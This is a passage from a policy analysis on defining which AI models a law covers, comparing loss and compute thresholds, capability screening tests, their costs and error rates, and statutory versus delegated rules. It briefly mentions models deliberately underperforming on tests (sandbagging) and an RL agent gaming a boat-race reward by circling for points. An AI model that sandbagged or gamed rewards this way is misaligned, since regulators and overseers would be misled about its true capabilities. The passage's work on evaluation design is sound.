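In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly a loss threshold would go out of date. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, then fitted a line that predicts the index score from the loss and the release date. At the same loss, models gained 6.9 index points a year (likely range 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. After two years, a model exactly at the threshold would score about 14 points higher, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading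 companies' closed models, particularly if a limit on loss pushed those companies to work harder on everything else. Kaplan has the same worry. Faisal reports that a cap on pretraining alone could lead companies to build smaller base models and rely more on later training, which may be less safe.

Some technical objections to loss are easier to answer. Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, so their average losses per token are not directly comparable. Suppose one company's system divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another's divides it into 800 tokens with an average loss of 1.25. The total loss is 1,000 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters, which is the same for everyone, removes the difference. Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Critics had also suggested that the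 shape of OpenAI's curve might be due to testing on code, since newer models train on more code. Ivanov measured the open models on code, web pages and other text, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result.

Cheating is harder to rule out. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could be as capable as any other model. Ivanov suspects companies could find subtler tricks, and a company hoping to stay outside a law would have reason to look for them.

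### Short tests in a dangerous field

General ability matters to these laws mainly because it suggests a model could do something dangerous. A tester can assess that danger more directly by testing the model in the relevant field. The Frontier Model Forum lists several automated benchmarks that developers use in this way. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark consists of questions whose answers might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. LAB-Bench tests practical tasks in biology research. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software faults, which indicates how well it can work on its own. A developer can also measure the model's loss on scientific papers during training, before it is ready for a normal test.

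Full evaluations go much further than low-cost tests. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique, and then test whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, testers might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

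A short test is better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that can't answer written questions about growing a virus is unlikely to be much help to a novice in a laboratory, but one that answers them all may still give poor advice when an experiment fails for no obvious reason. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, for models behind the frontier, comparing benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that developers have already judged safe is usually enough to assess the risk. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can stop testing.

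A model's general ability may predict much of its score on a specialized test. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* forecast scores on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research from a model's Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on people's votes between two models' answers. If a general rating predicts the hacking score well, a separate hacking test adds little for most models and is useful mainly for the exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can look ordinary on general tests and still have improved in an important narrow field. It adds that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may deserve separate study even in a model with unremarkable scores.

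To learn how often a short test would miss a model that a full evaluation would find dangerous, a regulator would have to run both on the same models. Scores on one benchmark can predict scores on another without revealing this miss rate. Dangerous models are rare, so the regulator would have few to compare. Even if the short test flagged all 20 dangerous models that full evaluations had identified, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a test with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of flagging all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A regulator may have to adopt a short test before anyone knows its miss rate to within ten percentage points, and then keep checking it by sending some low-scoring models for full evaluation.

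### What the tests cost

The main running cost of an automated test is the computation needed to produce the answers. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens while working through each of 1,000 questions, or 10 million tokens in all. At $15 per million tokens, the test costs $150. Five such benchmarks, enough to place the model on an index, cost $750. Tests in which the model works on its own for hours cost more. At the same price, a hundred tasks that each use a million tokens cost $1,500.

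Measuring loss takes even less compute, because the model only processes text and doesn't generate any. Ivanov measured loss for 19 models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, and left out one model only because it did not fit on the available machine.

Human time makes a full evaluation expensive. Six specialists working for six weeks at $100 an hour cost $144,000. A trial with 100 novices who each spend 40 hours in a laboratory at $30 an hour costs $120,000 in wages, excluding the laboratory and supervisors. These prices are assumptions, but even if any of them is far off, a low-cost evaluation would still cost far less than a full one, because the estimates are hundreds of dollars and hundreds of thousands.

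Most start-ups could therefore afford to run the automated tests. But someone has to write the questions, keep them secret and replace them. A set of 1,000 expert questions at $200 each would cost $200,000. A standards body or regulator could pay this once and spread the cost over every model it tested, which a start-up that had to write its own test could not do.

### Saturated tests and leaked questions

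Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score, a condition researchers call saturation. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, came out in 2020, when the best language model scored 43.9%. The online newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 later scored 86.4% and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without having seen the answer key, and companies have stopped reporting the score.

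Saturation makes a benchmark's estimate of a model's ability much less precise. Under the item response formula, the standard error of an estimate from one benchmark is approximately 1 / (a√(np(1 − p))), where p is the model's score. With 100 questions (n) and a slope (a) of 0.1, the standard error is 2 index points for a model that scores 50%, 4.6 points at 95%, and 10 points at 99%.

Expensive benchmarks also saturate. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. The range was so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test.

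Saturation, where models score near the maximum on a test, is less of a problem for deciding which models a law covers than for research, because the regulator only needs to know whether a model is above the cut-off. A model that scores 99% on a well-designed test with a 60% cut-off is clearly above it, even if its exact ability is uncertain. The regulator needs harder questions when it wants to raise the cut-off, or when so many ordinary models score 99% that the test no longer distinguishes more capable models from them.

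Leaked questions make a score too high. A model with a true score of 60% will score 68% if a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping the questions secret or writing new ones. Ivanov's text samples all dated from after the models' training data ended. Secrecy has to hold during the test too, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

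In a coverage test, though, a leak mostly hurts the developer, because a higher score brings more duties. Developers therefore want a low score from the regulator's test, even though they want high scores to advertise. A regulator can compare the screening result with the figures in the company's announcements and ask about any large difference.

### Effort, settings and comparability

A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out its ability, which researchers call elicitation. Apollo Research made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, where high means that developers have optimised the prompts, the tools and the software that lets the model act on its own. Epoch's public table lists many models with a setting such as "high" or "32k thinking", because reasoning models do better when they can reason for longer. A developer that wanted a low score could set a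 short time limit, leave out the tools, or test a model that refuses dangerous questions and count the refusals as wrong answers. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high one.

Better elicitation costs money, and a low-cost test cannot cover everything a determined user would try. But a standard could at least require the same reasonable effort from everyone by specifying the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of reasoning allowed. It could also require developers to submit a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The regulator could then set the cut-off slightly lower to allow for the ability that the test fails to elicit.

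Without such a standard, companies' results are hard to compare even when they use the same name for them. Anthropic's internal index began as a copy of Epoch's. According to the online guide *Epoch AI*, it now covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and overlaps too little with the public data for the two sets of scores to be comparable. For example, o3 scores 149 on the internal index and 147 on the public one. A 2-point difference hardly affects the argument about loss, but it could determine whether a law applies. Loss figures are also hard to compare across companies. Faisal reports that Kaplan put the OpenAI and Anthropic curves side by side but warned that only their shapes are comparable, since each company used its own text and units.

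### Work that a script cannot mark

Low-cost tests depend on answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on that kind of problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because answers are easy to check. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

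METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tried to measure some of that work. It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The models remained much stronger at coding than at tasks that call for judgment.

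These results suggest that a low-cost test will tend to overstate how useful a model is for open-ended projects, and planning an attack is partly an open-ended project. For screening, this is the safer error, because a full evaluation can correct it. But a low-cost test can also understate a model's abilities. Manipulating people, for example, has no answer key, so a model could become much better at it without any change in its score on an automatic test.

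The METR tasks also show why measurement keeps getting more expensive. When models could do only an hour's work, testers could hire people to do the same tasks and time them. A task that takes an expert several weeks is costly to time even once, so, according to Cotra, METR more often has to guess how long its longest tasks would take a person. Screening can avoid part of this cost because it only has to determine whether a model is past a level the regulator chose, not measure the strongest model in the world. By the time a level matters legally, testers may already have studied several models that reached it.

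### Scores without equal units

Lewis raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming. Without equal units, Lewis argues, nobody can say how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is speeding up.

The argument applies to each kind of score. Somebody who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than somebody who gets 4, but not 50% better. On the capability index, the distance between models depends on the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention. Other curves can fit the data equally well and would space the models differently. The index also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would rank the models but not measure the gaps between them. Lewis adds that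 people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If capability growth slowed while new benchmarks became more sensitive to small differences, the index could keep rising steadily.

How large a gain in capability looks depends on the units, as METR's time horizon shows. By Cotra's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. The 7-hour increase is larger than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5, but it is only about 1.3 doublings, which is a normal few months' progress on a trend that doubles every four months.

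A coverage test can avoid most of this difficulty by relying only on the order of models' scores, which Lewis accepts is usually roughly right. For example, a rule could cover every model that scores at least as high as GPT-5. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change the scores but not which models the rule covers. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers models at most a year behind the best, also needs only the order, because a tester can check whether a new model beats the best one from a year ago. A rule that covered every model within 10 points of the leader, or one that raised the cut-off by a fixed number of points each year, would be more fragile, because the size of a point depends on Epoch's choice of curve.

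Ranking models by general ability still doesn't rank them by danger. Lewis distinguishes what a test measures from what people care about, and a model can rank below another in general ability but be better at designing a pathogen. A short biology test would identify some of those models, which is a good reason to run one alongside the index even if the two scores usually agree.

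## Using compute and evaluation in sequence

A law can use training compute and capability evaluation in stages. Developers know their training compute early, but a compute threshold misses efficient models. A capability test finds more of them but can't be run until there is a model to test. The law can therefore start by exempting most developers with a low compute threshold or a spending test. Every remaining model then gets a screening evaluation, and a score at or above the cut-off flags it for a full evaluation, which determines whether the heavier duties apply.

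Regulators in other fields already work this way. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and proceeds to a thorough assessment only if it does.

In this design, the compute threshold can be much lower than 10^26 because it no longer has to identify the frontier models. It also needs to be lower, to cover more of the models that can reach frontier capabilities below a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways this can happen: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and letting a model compute for unusually long when answering. A lower threshold still would not cover a model whose maker downloads a finished model and adds only tools.

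Later stages can't catch a dangerous model that the filter exempts, because exempt models aren't tested. If the filter covers 90% of dangerous models and the screen flags 95% of those, together they find 85.5% of all dangerous models.

### When each stage can run

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses "determination time" to mean the earliest point at which someone can measure a quantity. This limits which duties the quantity can trigger.

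| Time | What the developer or regulator can measure | Duties that could start then |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, the developer's spending | Notifying the regulator, basic security, records of training data |
| During training | Compute used so far, pretraining loss, short benchmarks on unfinished versions | Stronger security, preparing for a full evaluation |
| After training | Screening evaluation, then full evaluation | Safeguards, limits on release |
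| After release | Retests, incidents, number of users | A new risk assessment, further safeguards |

Evaluation alone can't trigger the duties in the first row. Suppose a law requires developers to protect a model from theft during training, but covers only models that score above 60% on a test. The developer would not learn of the duty until training was over. The California report makes the same point about training data: a developer can hardly follow rules on choosing data if it finds out after deployment that it crossed a threshold. For this reason, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, wanted developers to be able to tell before training whether a law would cover a planned model.

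Forecasts fill some of the gap. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, which would give a regulator some warning partway through pretraining. Forecasts made before training are less reliable, and *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that forecasters disagree widely. A legislature could also use the developer's record. If a company's last model needed a full evaluation, the law could presume that its next one will too, unless the company plans a much smaller training run.

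Duties that start before training should be light, because a low compute threshold covers many harmless models. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Under the staged design, a developer could relax its security after a model passed the screen.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises another objection to capability tests, that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings the developer under the law. A compulsory screen removes much of that incentive, because every developer above the compute threshold has to take the same test. But a company might still avoid research that could reveal more than the screen does.

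### The cost of screening and of its mistakes

A screen's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless models that it passes. "Dangerous" here means that a full evaluation would find the model dangerous, so the calculation treats full evaluations as always correct. The total cost is the cost of screening, plus full evaluations of the flagged models, plus the expected loss from the dangerous models that the screen misses:

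total cost = N × s + F × [Se × D + (1 − Sp) × (N − D)] + L × (1 − Se) × D

N is the number of models, D the number of dangerous ones, s the price of a screen and F the price of a full evaluation. Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. L is the expected loss from one miss, which is the damage a disaster would do multiplied by how much a full evaluation and the duties that follow it would have reduced the chance of the disaster.

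The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 200 models exceed the compute figure in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A screen costs $5,000 and a full evaluation $500,000. The screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%.

Screening all 200 models costs $1 million. The screen flags 19 of the 20 dangerous models and 18 of the 180 harmless ones, and full evaluations of those 37 cost $18.5 million. The total is $19.5 million, compared with $100 million for fully evaluating every model. Screening saves $80.5 million and misses one dangerous model, so it pays only if the expected loss from that miss is below $80.5 million.

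The expected loss could plausibly be above or below that. If a disaster would cost $10 billion and a full evaluation would have reduced its probability by half a percentage point, the expected loss is $50 million and screening is cheaper. If the evaluation would have reduced the probability by a full percentage point, the expected loss is $100 million and the regulator should evaluate everything.

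It may not have the staff to do so. If a full evaluation takes six specialists six weeks, and each specialist works 48 weeks a year, evaluating 200 models a year would take about 150 people. Evaluating only the 37 flagged models would take about 28. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a threshold which creates too much demand for audits can encourage auditors to churn out poor ones, so trying to evaluate every model might make the evaluations worse.

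In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others keep their original values. The last column gives the expected loss per miss above which evaluating every model becomes cheaper.

| Change | Cost of screens and full evaluations | Dangerous models missed | Break-even loss per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19.5 million | 1 | $80.5 million |
| Sensitivity of 80% | $18.0 million | 4 | $20.5 million |
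| Sensitivity of 99% | $19.9 million | 0.2 | $400.5 million |
| Specificity of 50% | $55.5 million | 1 | $44.5 million |
| Screen costs $50,000 | $28.5 million | 1 | $71.5 million |
| Full evaluation costs $100,000 | $4.7 million | 1 | $15.3 million |
| Full evaluation costs $2 million | $75.0 million | 1 | $325.0 million |
| 5 dangerous models | $13.1 million | 0.25 | $347.5 million |
| 40 dangerous models | $28.0 million | 2 | $36.0 million |

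The screen's price matters much less than its sensitivity. Making the screen ten times as expensive lowers the break-even loss by only 11%, while a drop in sensitivity from 95% to 80% lowers it by about three-quarters. A regulator with money to spare should therefore spend it on a more sensitive screen. The case for screening also weakens as dangerous models become more common, because the same miss rate then lets more of them through.

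Sensitivity is also the input a regulator knows least about. A screen that flagged all 20 known dangerous models could still have a true miss rate of 14%. At that rate, it would miss 2.8 models in this example, and the break-even loss would be about $29 million.

### Setting the cut-off low

A regulator can raise a screen's sensitivity by lowering the cut-off, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose a lower cut-off in the example gives a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 80%. The screen then flags about 56 models, the cost rises from $19.5 million to $28.9 million, and the expected number of misses falls from 1 to 0.2. The regulator pays $9.4 million to avoid 0.8 misses, or about $12 million for each miss avoided, so the lower cut-off is better if a miss costs more than that.

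By the same reasoning, the regulator should flag a model for full evaluation whenever p, the chance that it is dangerous, is greater than F ÷ L, where F is the cost of the evaluation and L is the expected loss if the model is dangerous. Above that cut-off, the expected loss avoided, p × L, is greater than F. If the evaluation costs $500,000 and L is $50 million, the regulator should flag any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. About 99 out of 100 models at that cut-off would be harmless. Developers will complain about this, so it helps if the law or the standard explains the reason in advance.

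Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly recommend thresholds with a margin of safety because risk estimates are uncertain. For compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten, because later improvements in post-training could make a model more dangerous than it was when the regulator set the threshold.

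A low compute threshold is also good value. Suppose lowering it adds 100 models to the example, two of them dangerous. Screening them costs $500,000 and flags, on average, 1.9 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones. Fully evaluating the flagged models brings the total extra cost to $6.35 million, or about $3.3 million for each dangerous model found.

### Random checks and retests

In the original example, 163 models pass the screen and one of them is dangerous. Fully evaluating 20 of the 163, chosen at random, would cost the regulator $10 million and have a 12% chance of including the dangerous one. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find a single missed model, but they are a good way to detect that a screen has stopped working.

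Heim and Koessler warn that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, so evaluations may produce many false negatives. Suppose sensitivity falls to 50% because developers learn to keep their models' scores down, or because models acquire a dangerous skill that the screen doesn't test. Ten dangerous models would then be among the 172 that pass. The regulator would see the number of flagged models fall from 37 to 28 and might take this as good news. Checking 20 of the 172 at random would have a 72% chance of including at least one of the ten.

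A year in which checks find no dangerous models gives only limited reassurance. After 20 clean checks, the true share of dangerous models among those that passed the screen could still be as high as 14%. After 100, it could be about 3%, so a regulator should pool results over several years, as long as the screen and the models haven't changed much. It could also check more models just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, while still choosing some at random from all those that passed to estimate the overall rate.

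Random checks also discourage cheating. If a developer saves $5 million by getting a dangerous model through the screen, and the chance of a check is 12%, the penalty has to exceed about $42 million to make cheating unprofitable, assuming the check always exposes it. The regulator also needs to be able to repeat the screen itself. The California report cites a New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and widespread non-compliance followed. Outsiders with access to the model can reproduce evaluation results more easily than they can verify training compute.

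A pass applies only to the model as it was tested. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating risk assessments and updating safeguards when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges after release. For a low-cost screen, a sensible rule is to retest after any major change, such as more reinforcement learning, new tools or a much higher limit on how long the model may reason. The standard would have to define "major change", or developers would argue that each update was minor.

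Retesting every model every few months would be less sensible because, although the screens are cheap, false alarms lead to expensive evaluations. If errors were independent between tests, four tests a year would flag 34% of harmless models at least once, compared with 10% for one test. In the example, that would add about 44 full evaluations, costing $22 million. The real increase would probably be smaller, since a harmless model that passes once will usually pass again.

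### A compute threshold that falls over time

In 2023, before any of the current compute thresholds became law, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that would fall by formula as new models improved on standard benchmarks. They compared it to sums of money in American law that rise automatically with consumer prices. They did not work out a formula, but a simple one would be:

new threshold = old threshold × (compute needed now ÷ compute needed before)

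Both compute figures refer to the smallest training run that reaches a fixed benchmark score. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and reaching the score takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a model reaches the same score a year later with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold falls by a factor of five, to 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Unlike a fixed yearly cut to the threshold, a formula based on measured results adjusts when the pace of progress changes. This became more important in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, according to calculations by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. But some of that acceleration may come from larger training runs, and only the part that comes from better methods is a reason to lower the threshold.

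The formula depends on accurate compute figures, which developers often keep secret. It is also sensitive to unusual models. One distilled model that reached the score with 10^24 FLOP would cut the threshold in the example fiftyfold, to 2 × 10^23, and many weak models would then exceed it. Using the median of several efficient models would make the formula less sensitive to such outliers. The law could also fix each model's threshold on the day its training began, so that developers would know which figure applied to them.

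*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a looser version, in which regulators use a broad set of capability evaluations to recalibrate a compute threshold for pausing AI development. It keeps compute as the trigger because no set of evaluations can cover every unknown danger. Heim and Koessler think regulators should have room to change even an automatic threshold. In their view, efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall, because society may also get better at defending itself.

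A more direct correction would keep the threshold fixed and count effective compute, which is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. For example, 5 × 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient would count as 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler think this measure is better suited to companies' internal use, because researchers disagree about how to calculate it and outsiders would need confidential information to check it.

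Anderljung and colleagues also considered covering only models that exceed the most capable one already shown to be safe. They worried that a planned model might seem weaker because it used less compute and data, but be more capable because it used a better algorithm. A screening evaluation partly addresses this problem because it tests the finished model instead of predicting its ability from compute and data.

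A falling compute threshold works better as the first of several tests than as a law's only test. As the threshold falls, it covers more ordinary models, but a $5,000 capability evaluation can then exempt most of them.

### Filters based on spending

The filter can also depend on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending lets the law apply before training. They also suggest variants that count only spending on compute or combine the two measures.

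A spending test avoids several disputes about counting operations. Failed experiments, restarted runs and synthetic data all cost money, so a spending total would include them without a special rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, which would mean fewer revisions.

The California report cautions against thresholds based on general company features, such as number of employees. Small organisations can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and such a threshold could cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only AI spending, which largely avoids covering those large companies. Their $1 billion threshold would still exempt a company that spent $200 million on distilling a very capable model. However, they chose that figure for a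 law that would impose duties directly on companies above it. A filter that only triggers a $5,000 test could be set much lower, perhaps at $10 million. California has no such low first filter, because its revenue test only adds duties for developers that already meet its compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

A law can cover developers that meet both a spending test and a compute test, or either one. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, covers only developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over 12 months and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but expect companies to find ways around this definition. Only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion, so a company could move its research to smaller models, which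 may soon be better than older, larger ones.

A first filter should cover any model that meets either test. If each test covered 90% of dangerous models and their misses were unrelated, requiring both would miss 19% of dangerous models, while accepting either would miss 1%. In practice the gap would be narrower because the misses would overlap, since a developer that uses little compute also tends to spend less. Accepting either test also brings in more harmless models. Each costs $5,000 to screen, and each false alarm costs $500,000.

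## Fixed statutory rules and delegated standards compared

A staged coverage test needs a spending or compute figure for the first filter, a set of questions for the screen and a cut-off score. Someone has to choose these and update them. The legislature can write them into the statute, or it can leave some or all of them to a regulator or standards body.

### Settling the details before or after developers act

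*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a much-cited economic analysis, classifies laws by when their requirements are decided. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, specifies what is required before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or regulator decides what was required afterwards, when it applies the law to what somebody did.

Kaplow uses "standard" to mean an open-ended norm, which is almost the opposite of a technical standard. A technical standard that sets the questions, tools and cut-off score before a developer starts training is a rule in Kaplow's sense.

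A rule costs more to write, because somebody must do the research in advance. It costs less to apply, because developers, their lawyers and the regulator can all look up the answer. A rule is therefore worth writing when many similar cases will arise. If a rule costs R to write and r to apply to each case, and an open-ended norm costs S to write and s to apply, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases, n, is large enough:

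n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose a detailed screening test costs $2 million to develop and $5,000 to run on each model. A law that instead covers any model "capable of contributing to a catastrophe" costs $100,000 to write, but developers then spend $100,000 per model on lawyers and experts to find out whether the law applies. The test is cheaper if it screens more than 20 models before it needs replacing. With 200 models a year and a new test every year, the test costs $3 million a year and the open-ended wording about $20 million. With 10 models a year, the open-ended wording is cheaper, at $1.1 million against $2.05 million.

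These costs are lower for a fixed FLOP figure than for either alternative, because a legislature can copy the figure from another law and a developer can apply it with a calculator. Its main drawback is that it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. The comparison has to include these errors, which grow as the figure ages.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. A FLOP figure is simple and a test with 1,000 questions is complicated, but both are rules if developers can read them in advance. Moving the detail out of the statute doesn't by itself make the law vague, but keeping the detail secret does. A classified benchmark, such as the one in the American executive order of June 2026, works much like an open-ended norm for developers because they can't look it up.

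### How specific a requirement should be, and who should specify it

Kaplow says little about who should write the rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers both that question and how specific each safety requirement for frontier AI should be. It describes a range from principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, to rules, such as that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Principles adapt better to change, while rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can encourage companies to tick boxes.

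Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how developers follow them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. The law would probably become more rule-based over time. Their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. It also assumes that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that frontier developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

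The assumptions fit a full evaluation well because few models need one, the methods are still changing, and a developer can propose a plan for the regulator to judge. But they fit the coverage test badly, since a developer that would benefit from a low score should not design the test that decides whether the law applies to it. Start-ups also need to know whether they are covered, and they can't handle uncertainty as easily as frontier developers can. The coverage test should therefore be specific from the start, and somebody other than the developer should write it.

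That still leaves a choice between the legislature and a technical body. If regulators lack the expertise to write detailed rules, most legislatures have even less. But a regulator can test models and hire evaluators, which is easier for one short screen than for every safety practice in a laboratory.

### When a legal measure drifts from its purpose

Most rules use something easy to observe as a stand-in for what the legislature cares about. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls it "governance misspecification" when the stand-in fails and the rule no longer serves its purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the race quickly. Instead, the agent scored more by driving in circles, collecting the same power-ups and crashing into other boats.

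One of LawAI's legal examples closely resembles a compute threshold. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added royalties to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become standard household appliances, and wrote a detailed definition of the devices the law covered. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law did not apply, because the player copied its music from a computer hard drive and the definition left out such copies. The court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

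A compute threshold is similarly based on the assumption that advanced models will come from very large training runs. Developers who find a method that needs less compute can fall outside the law without trying to, and others may avoid it deliberately. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth", but the Soviet Union built missiles that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that covered these missiles until 1979.

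LawAI suggests using fewer proxies, stating a rule's purpose in its text, and reviewing and updating the rule often. It accepts that rules will be imperfect, noting that a speed limit prohibits some safe driving but is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

Delegating a capability test makes it easier to replace when it fails, though a benchmark is still a proxy and may fail sooner than a FLOP count does. A regulator can replace a saturated benchmark without a new statute, using the law's statement of purpose to determine what the new one must measure. If the statute contains only a number, the regulator has neither the power to change the test nor guidance on what to measure instead.

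### Four ways to write the coverage test

A legislature can put a fixed number in the statute, as California does. It can also let a regulator amend that number, as the EU does. It can name compute as the measure but leave the number to secondary rules. Or it can describe the capabilities that concern it and leave the test to technical standards.

| | Fixed number | Number a regulator can amend | Number left blank | Capability wording, test left to standards |
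|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty before training | High | High, if changes spare models already in training | None until the rules exist, then high | Lower, because the developer must forecast a score |
| Speed of revision | Slow: needs a new statute | Months | Months | Quick for new questions, slow for a new method |
| Cost to small firms | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | A cheap test, unless a spending filter exempts them |
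| Resistance to gaming | Weak against distillation and split training | Weak, but the regulator can lower the number | Weak, but the regulator can lower the number | Better against both, weaker against deliberately low scores |
| Outside verification | Needs records of chip use | Needs records of chip use | Needs records of chip use | Outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test |
| Democratic control | Strongest | Legislature sets the starting point and can limit changes | Legislature chooses the measure but not how many models it covers | Legislature sets the purpose, and others decide how to measure it |
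| Exposure to lobbying | Mostly before the vote | Before the vote and at each revision | Mostly after the vote | After the vote, in technical committees that few outsiders follow |

The first three options miss differences between models that training compute doesn't capture, even if a regulator can change the compute figure. Only the capability wording lets the regulator treat two models with the same training compute differently.

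A capability cut-off leaves developers uncertain before training about whether they will be covered, though this is mostly a problem for those near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 150 on a capability index and a developer can forecast its model's score with a standard error of 4 points. A developer that expects a score of 140 has less than a 1% chance of crossing the cut-off. One that expects 148 has about a 31% chance and should prepare to be covered. Because methods of counting compute differ, compute thresholds also create uncertainty, but less of it.

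The effect of lobbying on the two approaches is harder to compare. Developers have staff who can follow a technical consultation for months, while newspapers and campaigners are most attentive when a parliament votes. That favours setting the number in statute. But a company that wins a high statutory number keeps its advantage until the legislature returns to the subject, whereas a regulator can correct a poor choice.

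### South Korea's number left blank

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the third option. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32, as translated in Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, applies to an AI system whose "cumulative amount of computation for learning" reaches "the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree". A presidential decree is a binding secondary rule that the government issues without a vote in the assembly. Companies that provide such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

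The decree sets the figure at 10^26 FLOP and adds two conditions: the system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and its risks must be able to broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes two further layers below the decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. The assembly chose the measure and the duties, the decree determines which systems are covered, and the lower layers explain how to comply.

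#### How long it took

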